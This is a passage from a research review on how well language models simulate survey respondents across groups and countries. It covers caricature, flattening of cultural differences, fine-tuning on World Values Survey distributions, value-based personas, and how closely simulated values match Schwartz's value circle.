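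When the models were asked what it is like to belong to a group, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. The difference was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. For example, when GPT-4 gave the views of someone with impaired vision on immigration, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote one more positively, tasks where identity made little difference to the answers.

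Wang and colleagues suggest that writers rarely state their identity in a text, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" may well come from someone outside the group. Names are more closely tied to authors, and giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Using names helped less with white identities. The same problem could affect simulations of people from different countries, since foreigners wrote many of the English texts that mention Kenyans, but Wang and colleagues studied only groups within the United States.

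They also found that all four models flattened differences within groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories across 100 replies. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent but still varied less than human answers on every measure of meaning.

They argue that this happens because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, but this explanation is less convincing than their results. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model assigns each continuation its true probability, so a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce people's disagreement. Ziaei found that the variation fell once training on example replies began, which points to post-training instead. Wang and colleagues also got flat answers from a model trained on replies without moralising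 content, but this doesn't contradict Ziaei, because that model had also learned from example replies.

The word "caricature" has another meaning in Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, a study of GPT-4's open-ended text. They require two things of a caricature: a program can distinguish the persona's text from text with no persona (individuation), and the text dwells on the persona at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). To measure exaggeration, they represent each text as a list of numbers and calculate its similarity to a scale with typical words about the topic at one end and typical words about the persona at the other. If s is the similarity for the text being tested, their score is

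(s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where s_topic is the similarity for text about the topic with no persona, and s_persona is the similarity for text by the persona with no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona made no difference on this scale, and 1 means that the topic made none.

In simulated forum posts, the scores were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. For instance, the simulated non-binary person wrote about identity when asked about computers and electronics. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, which suggests that a precise survey question may be less prone to caricature than an open-ended prompt.

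All of these comparisons are with GPT-4's own default text, so they don't show whether the simulated groups differ more than real ones. The caricature score can also miss stereotypes. With no topic given, the female persona's posts scored low even though they contained gender stereotypes, such as a woman praising her new vacuum cleaner.

### Moral distances between languages

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) examine whether flattening affects some pairs of countries more than others. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the WVS and the European Values Study about whether acts such as tax fraud, abortion or political violence are justifiable. They asked each question ten times in each language of a country's survey, without naming the country in the prompt, and weighted each language's average answer by its share of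 that country's interviews. The simulated Swiss answer, for example, is about 70 per cent German, 25 per cent French and 5 per cent Italian.

The distance between two countries is the root mean square of the differences between their average answers. In the simulation, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys, while distances within each group mostly grew slightly. A single figure for the spread between countries could therefore hide the narrowing of the largest cultural divide.

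Most of this convergence came from questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. The model also condemned bribery, tax fraud and similar offences almost equally in every language, which removed differences that exist in the surveys.

Answers about political violence showed the opposite pattern. People in nearly every country reject it, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to the middle of the scale or beyond. This would probably count as caricature under CDP. It doesn't fit Cheng and colleagues' definition, in which a caricature exaggerates something true of its subject, because the model invented these differences.

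The study's design causes some of the flattening. Argentina, Chile and Mexico are all assigned the same Spanish answers, so the simulated distance between them is zero. Quirks of translation may also have exaggerated the differences between other countries. Because prompt language is a weak cue to a country's values, the study is better evidence of what users of each language receive by default than of the model's knowledge of their countries.

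### Why large recent models can look better

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four large models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models compressed the differences between countries in only three of the eight combinations of model and map axis. This seems hard to reconcile with the severe distortions in Chae and colleagues' audit.

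There is little direct evidence that the models flatten differences between countries because they are too small, although the audit tested none larger than 27 billion parameters. The 27B version of Qwen3.5 was more accurate than the 9B version, reducing the error of detailed personas from 0.133 to 0.085, but it did not restore the differences between countries, as CDP stayed at about 28 per cent.

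How the answers were collected probably matters more. Daryani and colleagues asked the models to state how responses would be distributed, while Chae and colleagues collected single answers, which tend to repeat the most typical reply. Another problem is that their detailed personas gave every country the same kinds of people. Calibrating the simulated population to survey data can restore some of the missing variation, but neither study did this.

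The results also look further apart than they are because they are reported in different measures. The detailed personas' CDP values of 14 to 28 per cent on the WVS imply that the typical gap between countries was roughly 37 to 53 per cent of its real size. Eriksson and colleagues got a similar result when they asked large recent models to estimate average ratings of everyday behaviour. After they corrected for sampling noise in the survey, the standard deviation between societies in the models' estimates was 47 to 54 per cent of the real one, which is equivalent to a CDP of around 25 per cent.

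Large models therefore sometimes understate the differences that surveys find between countries, even when the prompt asks about a population rather than for one person's answer. Eriksson and colleagues may have got different results from Daryani and colleagues because they asked different questions. Researchers have published and discussed the map's ten indicators for decades, so models have had many chances to learn where countries stand on them. Far less text compares how 90 societies judge everyday behaviour.

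Combining questions into an axis could also hide flattening. Suppose an axis averages six equally variable items, and countries' scores on any two of them correlate at 0.4 in the survey. A model that relied on a general impression of each country as traditional or modern might raise that correlation to 0.8. Even if it shrank the differences between countries on every item by a fifth, the stronger correlation would leave them about 3 per cent further apart on the axis than in the survey. Comparing the spread between countries on each of the ten indicators would show whether this happens.

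## Fitting the simulation to human survey data

A prompt that only names a country or a profile relies on what the model learned from its training text. Researchers can also use real survey data by training the model on published results, putting individual people's answers into persona prompts, or statistically adjusting the model's output so that it varies as much as people's answers do. All of these methods need some of the data that synthetic respondents are supposed to replace, so their value depends on how well they work for questions and populations that the researchers left out of that data.

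### Training on response distributions

Many studies have measured the mismatch between models and people, but few have tried to train it away, as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out. One attempt comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on Wave 7 of the WVS. Each training example consists of a question with lettered options, the name of a country, and the share of that country's respondents who chose each option. The researchers read the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the survey:

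Loss = Σ P(human) · ln [P(human) / P(model)]

The sum runs over the answer options, and training adjusts the model to reduce this sum. In the invented Thai example, 39, 50, 9 and 2 per cent of people chose the four levels of happiness, while the model's shares were 10, 80, 9 and 1 per cent. The loss is 0.31. The first option adds 0.53, because the model gave only 10 per cent to an answer that 39 per cent of people chose, and the second subtracts 0.24. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people chose approaches zero, so it heavily penalises a model that puts almost all its probability on the most typical answer.

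Cao and colleagues trained on survey data from 46 countries and about 150 questions. They held back eight African countries, eleven countries with a medium GDP, and the questions on politics. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, as a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they also tested the trained model with prompts that named a random country instead of the right one.

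| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Training questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

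The trained model did better with new countries than with new questions. The other Llama model and two older Vicuna models showed the same pattern, but three models based on Alibaba's Qwen did about as well on new questions as on familiar ones.

Most of the improvement remains even when the prompt names the wrong country. For African countries, 76 per cent of the gain remains on familiar questions and 84 per cent on new ones. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly how people in general spread their answers, and only a little about how Kenyans differ from others. Results from the base version of the same Llama model support this interpretation. On new questions in the training countries, its score rose only from 0.749 to 0.770, close to the assistant version's final score. Much of the assistant's larger gain probably came from correcting its tendency to concentrate on one answer.

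The control is imperfect because the random country is sometimes similar to the right one, and because countries often give similar answers, which limits how much the right name could add. But another check suggests that the model partly memorised the questionnaire. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the score for African countries on familiar questions fell from 0.881 to 0.820, a slightly larger drop than when they named the wrong country. The drop is small compared with the effect of training, as Cao and colleagues note, but moving "agree" from A to C shouldn't reduce the accuracy of a model that had learned what Kenyans think.

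The training transferred to another survey. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the assistant model picked the most common answer in the medium-GDP countries 57 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent before training. However, both trained and untrained models understated the differences between countries.

Training on more survey data may improve the fit. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled SubPOP, a collection of opinion-survey results 6.5 times as large as earlier ones, and trained models on it to predict how subpopulations answer. This reduced the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternatives. The distance measures how far the predicted answers must move along the scale to match the real ones. These results are for subpopulations, so they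 don't show whether a larger dataset would also help with countries missing from it.

### What happens to everyone else

Training on one population can make a model worse at simulating another. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026. They asked models to answer as each of 63 demographic groups from the United States, China and Slovakia, rating the importance of God from 1 to 10. They then trained two models, each on the five groups where its errors were largest, using those groups' answers to other WVS questions and excluding those about religion. Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, had 1,180 training pairs, and its five groups were all American. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had 1,003, and its five groups were all Chinese men.

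Bielik's error for its five target groups fell by 16.8 per cent on average, and all five improved. Qwen's error rose by 13.9 per cent. The rest of the results make even Bielik's success look doubtful:

| Groups outside the training data | Change in Bielik's error | Change in Qwen's error |
|---|---|---|
| American | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Before training, the five groups Bielik simulated worst were all American, and afterwards they were all groups of Chinese people over 50. The average over the 58 untrained groups did not change significantly, because gains for Slovaks offset part of the losses for Chinese groups.

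The researchers conclude that Bielik learned transferable patterns in how Americans answer surveys. A simpler explanation is that training raised the model's ratings for almost everyone it simulated. This would make it more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, who rate the importance of God at 6.7 and 6.4 on average, and less accurate for Chinese respondents, who average 2.8. Qwen's ratings for elderly Chinese men also rose, although it had trained on the answers of Chinese men. If American and Chinese data both raise the ratings, the increase probably has little to do with either culture.

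The choice of training target may have contributed. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the models on each group's most common answer, whereas Cao and colleagues used the whole distribution. In the Thai example, a model that perfectly learned the most common answer would say "2" every time. Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested only one question in three countries, and their two models differ in size as well as training data, so the study can't show how often such side effects occur, but it does show that researchers need to separately check the groups they didn't train on.

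### Personas built from people's own answers

Training of this kind requires a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't release for their flagship models. Putting human data into the prompt avoids this problem. The prompt can include a person's demographic profile, but age and education only weakly predict what a person thinks. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Abels and colleagues instead use the person's values directly.

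Their method starts from the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. For every possible answer to each item, they had a language model write one sentence beginning with "You" that describes a person who would give it. To simulate Moldova, they draw real Moldovan respondents from the WVS, look up their ten answers, and join the ten matching sentences into a persona. The model then answers a new question as that person, and the researchers read its probabilities for the options. With N personas, the simulated share of answer r to question q is

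P(r | q) = (1/N) Σ p(r | q, persona n)

Because the personas come from real respondents, their values occur in the same combinations and proportions as in the sample. Moldovans who consider God important but accept abortion, for example, are about as common among the personas as in the survey. This corrects a weakness in the detailed personas that Chae and colleagues tested, which gave every country the same mix of people.

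A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may infer that the person is conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore asked for sentences that discourage such inferences, and these gave smaller errors than sentences written without this instruction. Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences made no significant difference.

They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, lie at the outer edge of the map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's average answers better than country prompts or demographic personas did. Predictions improved most for countries that probably have little text in the training data, such as Ghana. Country prompts already worked fairly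 well for the United Kingdom, so the gap in accuracy between well and poorly represented countries narrowed substantially.

Adding a nationality made a large difference for demographic personas but only a modest one for personas that described a person's values. Most of what the models had been inferring from a country's name was apparently information about these values, or at least the values could substitute for it. The ten items weren't equally useful for every country. The post-materialist index reduced the error for Japan and Sweden but increased it for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

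### Longer profiles and life stories

In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) have a model turn up to 232 of a WVS respondent's roughly 290 answers into a life story, grouped by theme and addressed to "you". In three separate prompts, a model then predicts and explains the person's answer to a held-out question, based on their beliefs and reasoning, their emotions, or their habits of behaviour. In a final prompt, it weighs the three explanations and chooses an answer. Accuracy was more than 10 per cent higher than when software picked out the most relevant earlier answers and put only those in the prompt. Accuracy also rose as the model received more information about the person.

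A longer profile doesn't always help. In *Beyond Demographics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o matched American respondents' WVS answers 32.3 per cent of the time when given their demographics and ideology, and 33.1 per cent when also given the three most relevant of their earlier opinions. A prompt with just three demographic facts reached 37.0 per cent. The paper's own method, in which the model guesses a personality type and stress level from the demographics before answering, reached 38.1 per cent. Since the guess is based on the same demographics, it can't add information about the person, so the gain must come from how the model uses those demographics. Some of ValueSim's gain may likewise come from its several rounds of reasoning.

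The best-known personas of this kind are built from interviews rather than survey answers. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model each person's interview. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents predicted the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. Normalised accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the share of answers the person repeated when asked the same questions again. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, an agent with a score of 85 per cent would be right 68 per cent of the time.

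Judging predictions against the consistency of a person's own answers is fairer than expecting perfect agreement, because nobody could predict those answers much better than that consistency allows. However, interviewing a thousand people takes 2,000 hours, and a researcher who can interview them could also ask them the survey questions.

### Correcting the spread of the answers

Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than people's. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which replaces each option's probability p with a share proportional to p^(1/T). On an ordered scale, this also moves the average, usually toward the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

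q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β · r(k))

r(k) is the numerical value of option k. T sets the spread, and β tilts the distribution toward one end of the scale just enough to restore the original average. A computer finds β by trying values until the averages match.

Suppose a model gives one simulated Thai respondent the probabilities from the earlier example, with an average answer of 2.01. Setting T to 2 spreads the probabilities out but raises the average to 2.11. Adding a β of about −0.175 returns the average to 2.01. The percentages below are rounded.

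| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 9% | 1% | 2.01 |
| Temperature only | 20% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 2.11 |
| Temperature and tilt | 24% | 56% | 16% | 4% | 2.01 |

The researchers chose T for each question using the human answers to all the other questions, so the correction never used the answers it was supposed to match. The spread of the corrected distributions was much closer to that of the real ones.

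The correction preserves the original average, so an average that was wrong stays wrong. The spread of a population's answers comes from differences between people's expected answers and from uncertainty about each person's answer. The correction doesn't change any persona's expected answer, so all the variation it adds is uncertainty. The simulated population can therefore have the right share of people at each point on the scale but the wrong people at those points. That is good enough for charting how a country answered, but not for studying which Thais are unhappy.

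### Whether the method needs a model of culture

One objection to value personas is that they are circular, because some persona items closely resemble the test questions. The importance of God is one of the ten persona items, and the importance of religion is one of the 35 test questions. A simple linear regression could predict the second from the first. It would do well for Ghana even with no information about the country, because Ghanaians' answers about God already show how religious they are. The test question on divorce is also close to the persona items on abortion and homosexuality, and the one on life satisfaction is close to the item on happiness.

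The large improvements for poorly represented countries are what we would expect if this objection is right. Country prompting leaves the simulated answers for those countries too close to the Western default, and real answers to related questions move them away from it. The objection applies even more strongly to ValueSim, since a profile of 232 answers will often contain a near-duplicate of the question to be predicted.

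However, the improvement from value personas wasn't confined to a few questions, and the test included more distant topics such as trust in the police and private ownership. Abels and colleagues also gave the models the same ten answers as plain survey responses instead of sentences. This worked substantially worse, so the models were using the meaning of the descriptions in some way. But neither result shows that a language model was necessary, because Abels and colleagues compared value personas only with other prompts. They mention an American study by Miranda and Balbi in which value-based prompts predicted aggregate answers better than a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

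Ku and colleagues made a similar comparison at the level of individuals, using a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's election in January 2024. For each respondent, the language model received five demographic facts and 28 answers, and predicted 14 other answers. The two sets of questions covered many of the same subjects, such as trust in different institutions. The statistical models learned from about 960 other respondents whose answers to those 14 questions were known. The last column shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

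| Method | Exact matches | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Demographics added almost no useful information beyond the 28 answers, and the random forest predicted more accurately from those answers than any language model did. Ku and colleagues emphasise that the best language model, Qwen, reached about 90 per cent of the forest's accuracy without training on any Taiwanese respondents. But always guessing the most common answer reaches 80 per cent of the forest's accuracy. The forest improved on that baseline by 11.7 percentage points and Qwen by 5.5, a little under half as much. The language models also had human data to work from,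 because their prompts included the population's response distributions.

The gap between the language models and the forest varied by topic. The language models averaged 67.2 per cent and the forest 66.3 on which party would best improve welfare. A respondent's party largely determines this answer, and parties work in much the same way in many countries. The language models averaged 23.3 per cent and the forest 56.1 on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is the central division in Taiwanese politics and has no close Western parallel. The language models did poorly on it even though the prompts included the respondent's national identity and views on the pace of both outcomes.

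The language models did worst on this question, where knowledge of Taiwan in particular should have mattered most. Training to avoid sensitive topics may explain part of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. When Ku and colleagues removed the models' tendency to refuse, Gemma's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0 to 18.5 per cent, while gpt-oss's fell from 28.2 to 18.6 per cent.

The random forest also has a serious limitation, because it can't predict answers to a question until some people have answered it. Data from related surveys can sometimes solve this problem. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) trained statistical models on one large American survey and predicted answers in another with good results, but both surveys had asked the same questions. A language model's main advantage over a regression is that it can attempt a question nobody has asked before. A good test would compare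 the two on a new question after giving the regression a small pilot sample of answers.

The same objection applies to fitting a model to whole countries. Cao and colleagues found that their training generally beat a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of similar cases. In the European comparison described earlier, however, an average of neighbouring countries predicted national results better than prompts did. These results suggest that a model may be worth the effort only if it is trained, although the two studies used different surveys and countries.

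### Populations that nobody has surveyed

Simulation would be most useful where no human data exist, but these methods largely depend on such data. Interview-based agents need interviews, and value personas need respondents to sample from. A researcher could borrow respondents from a neighbouring country, but would then mainly be simulating that country. The statistical correction could reuse a value of T from elsewhere, but it can't correct an average.

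A model trained on other countries can still be used. The closest test is Cao and colleagues' evaluation on new questions in African countries, since the training data included neither those questions nor those countries. Naming the right country instead of a random one raised the similarity by between 0.012 and 0.032, depending on the model. This gain is the part of the trained models' accuracy that depends on which country is named. It may not be trivial, because Chae and colleagues found that the real differences between countries are also small compared with the models' errors. But it does not guarantee that the simulated country will differ from others in the right direction on any particular question.

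Even this test is easier than simulating a country with no survey data, because the WVS surveyed Kenya and Nigeria, and its published results may have been in the models' original training text. Countries without surveys are also unlikely to be a random sample. War, poverty or government restrictions often keep interviewers out, and the same conditions reduce how much people write online. Errors are therefore probably larger for these countries than for surveyed ones, but the difference can't be measured without a survey.

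A small survey would remove most of these difficulties. Abels and colleagues found that accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so a modest sample answering ten questions might be enough to build a usable set. But the accuracy of small samples depended on who was in them, and recruiting a representative sample accounts for much of a survey's cost. Once interviewers have found the right people, asking them the remaining questions directly costs comparatively little.

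## Whether simulated values hang together as people's do

A simulated population can give each answer in the right proportion and still combine the answers in ways real people rarely do. Real people who care a lot about obedience, for example, usually care less about excitement. Most tests of these patterns use Shalom Schwartz's theory, because it predicts which values go together.

### A circle of values

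Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people's choices, and distinguishes ten by the motive behind each. He arranges them in a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, while universalism is concern for all people and for nature.

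Neighbouring values on the circle have compatible aims, and opposite values conflict. Someone who seeks new experiences will often also want to act independently, and both aims conflict with fitting in. The two main oppositions are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). A refined version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

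Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, note that researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries. Their benchmark is a study of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, whose values formed a circle in the order the theory predicts. People in different societies also rank the values similarly on average, placing care for those close to them near the top and dominance over others near the bottom.

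The correlations behind the circle can be weak. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values people showed in their conversations and found correlations fell steadily from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones.

### From correlations to a map

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in sentences such as "It is important to him never to annoy anyone". Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. Researchers average each respondent's ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's overall average, so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't seem to value everything. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of values.

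Suppose four values have these invented correlations:

| | Stimulation | Power | Conformity | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Power | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Conformity | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Universalism | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance. The two opposite pairs are 1.4 apart, and all other pairs are 1 apart. A square with sides of 1 has a diagonal of 1.41, so the four values fit almost exactly on the corners of a square, which all lie on a circle. If self-direction had a correlation of 0.3 with stimulation, the two would be only 0.7 apart. If all the values were uncorrelated, every distance would be 1, and they would not fit on a flat page, because no four points on a flat page are all the same distance apart.

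With ten or 19 values, multidimensional scaling finds the positions on the page that best fit the distances between them. To compare a model's map with the human one, researchers shift and rotate the model's map until the two match as closely as possible (Procrustes analysis), then add up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match scores 0. If the maps are also scaled to the same size, 19 points scattered at random would score about 0.9 on average.

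### Which prompts produce the circle

Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item version of the questionnaire, 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a certain title and surname, someone of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, a short persona the model had written itself, or a person with one important value. The last kind, the value anchor, used short phrases from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The scores below are for a temperature of 0.7, and lower is better.

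| Model | Basic | Name | Demographics | Written persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

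With the basic prompt, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers every time or to give inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. GPT-4's map was about as far from the human one as a random map would be. Value anchors gave the best match, or tied for it, for five of the six models, and came close to the best for the sixth, Gemma 2 27B.

The models' average ranking of the values also resembled people's, with a rank correlation above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. There were some large differences, however. Protecting nature ranks twelfth of the 19 values among people, but with value anchors at a temperature of 0 it came fourth for GPT-4 and sixth for Gemini Pro.

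Value anchors work because they also change the scores of values they don't mention. The anchored value scores highest, its neighbours score nearly as high, and the scores fall to their lowest on the far side of the circle. Rozen and colleagues found that a sine curve fits this pattern well. If the curve fitted perfectly and the anchors were evenly spread around the circle, the correlation between values i and j across the simulated population would be

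r(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is a value's angle on the circle. Neighbours would have a strong positive correlation, values a quarter-turn apart would have none, and opposites would have a correlation of −1.

### Values and behaviour

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended the method to behaviour. Each prompt named one of the ten values and gave Schwartz's description of it. The prompt for power mentions social status, prestige, and control over people and resources. They tested seven open models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B, running each prompt 100 times and asking over five million questions in total.

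They then combined the runs into populations. An earlier study had found that up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value, so the best-performing mix drew that share from runs with no value prompt. Its similarity to the human map averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.88 for Llama-3-70B. A mix with equal shares of the ten value prompts averaged 0.79. These figures are 1 minus the normalised Procrustes error, although the paper calls them correlations. On this measure, ten points scattered at random would average a little under 0.2.

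Yehudai and colleagues calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour in the simulated population, then correlated these figures with the corresponding figures for humans.

| Behaviour measure | Human sample | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping or giving away money in a game | 46 Israeli students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behaviour | About 1,900 people in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
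| Big Five personality traits | 246 Israeli students | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Choice of charitable cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Helping and sharing | 585 young Italians | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

The best result was measured against the weakest human benchmark, a sample of 46 students. At that size, a correlation between a value and a choice has a standard error of about 0.15, so the human pattern is uncertain. Nearly all the results were statistically significant, but the test treated 100 resamplings of the model's output as independent observations. Even a small correlation would therefore be significant, and the test did not account for the uncertainty in the human data. The five million questions came from only ten value prompts and one neutral prompt, so the simulated population had at most eleven distinct kinds of people.

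The descriptions in the prompts overlap with some of the behaviour questions. For example, the description of benevolence includes "being helpful", and the helping scale measures how often people help others. But helping had the lowest average correlation of the behaviours, which suggests that this overlap does not explain the results. The personality result is harder to attribute to shared wording, although the models may have learned the published links between values and personality from their training text.

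### Too little variation and too much coherence

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5 the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. They chose this version, published in 2023, because its items were unlikely to be in the model's training text.

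Even at the settings that produced the most variation, the variance of GPT-3.5's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, depending on the moral domain (a standard deviation roughly 7 to 11 times smaller). The pattern of correlations between care, loyalty, purity and the other domains also differed substantially from the human one. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 does poorly at reproducing the links between traits that psychologists have established.

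This doesn't contradict the results with value anchors, because the prompts gave GPT-3.5 no persona. Abdurahman and colleagues compare the procedure to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. Correlations across such runs reflect fluctuations in one default profile, whereas the human correlations reflect differences between people. Rozen and colleagues also got poor results from their basic prompt. Default profiles remain narrow in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that the values of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group in the WVS.

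Personas add variation but can make simulated people's answers too strongly correlated with one another. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models' answers to workplace questionnaires with those of Lithuanian employees. The average correlation between items was 0.25 for 100 real employees. The median for the 47 simulated samples was 0.36, and 42 of them exceeded the human figure. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result for simulated philosophers.

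An earlier audit of the same employees, *Plausible but Not Valid*, shows how this can mislead researchers. It tested seven indirect effects, in which one trait influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four of them were significant in the simulated data. The language models generally got the direction of real relationships right, but the best of the 37 matched the human data no better than a statistical model fitted to other employees' answers. The language model scored 0.81 and the statistical model 0.82, while real answers from the same 100 people scored 0.89.

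These employees answered questions about work rather than Schwartz's values, but value prompts could easily cause the same problem. In the idealised sine-curve population, opposite values have a correlation of −1, so we could predict exactly how much someone values the opposite of stimulation from how much they value stimulation. Real people are much less predictable. A comparison of maps wouldn't detect the exaggeration, because it measures how the values are arranged and depends little on how strong the correlations are. The behaviour scores wouldn't detect it either, because they are correlations.

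### What a model has learned if it reproduces the circle

It's tempting to infer from these results that models have learned how human values are organised. Put as an argument:

1. People's values form a circle of compatible and conflicting goals.
2. The values of suitably prompted models form the same circle.
3. The prompts don't contain the circle.
4. The best explanation is that the model learned from its training text how people's values go together.
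5. The model has therefore learned how human values are organised.

The first premise has strong support. The second holds for the arrangement of the values but probably not for the strength of their correlations, and whether it holds depends on the prompt. One objection to the third is that the prompts contain the theory's own definitions. If a prompt describes someone as valuing obedience and politeness, a high score for conformity shows only that the model can follow instructions.

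But a prompt about conformity doesn't specify how much the person values stimulation or power. If each of the ten prompts raised only the score of its own value, and there were equal numbers of each persona, every pair of values would have a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. Neighbouring values would have the same correlation as opposite ones, so the values wouldn't form a circle. The circle therefore depends on how each prompt affects the other nine values.

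The definitions could still contribute, because they are fairly long and some of them overlap. The one for tradition mentions being humble and respectful, and the one for conformity mentions politeness and obedience. Yehudai and colleagues tested shorter prompts that only named the value, and checked whether personas with opposing values agreed with different yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality. With full descriptions they did, as the theory predicts, but with names alone the pattern was less consistent, so the full descriptions account for some of the pattern.

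They aren't essential, though. Rozen and colleagues' anchors were only short phrases, and the two Gemma models came close to the human map with prompts that mentioned no values, only a name or demographic facts. The Gemma result is the best evidence for the third premise, but it is limited to two models, and GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did badly with demographic facts.

In another test, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a completed values questionnaire. Across the seven models, the average match with human links between values and behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire than with the description, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore infer a person's behaviour from their answers without a definition. However, a model given a value prompt had filled in the questionnaires, so the answers already contained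 the structure the prompt had produced.

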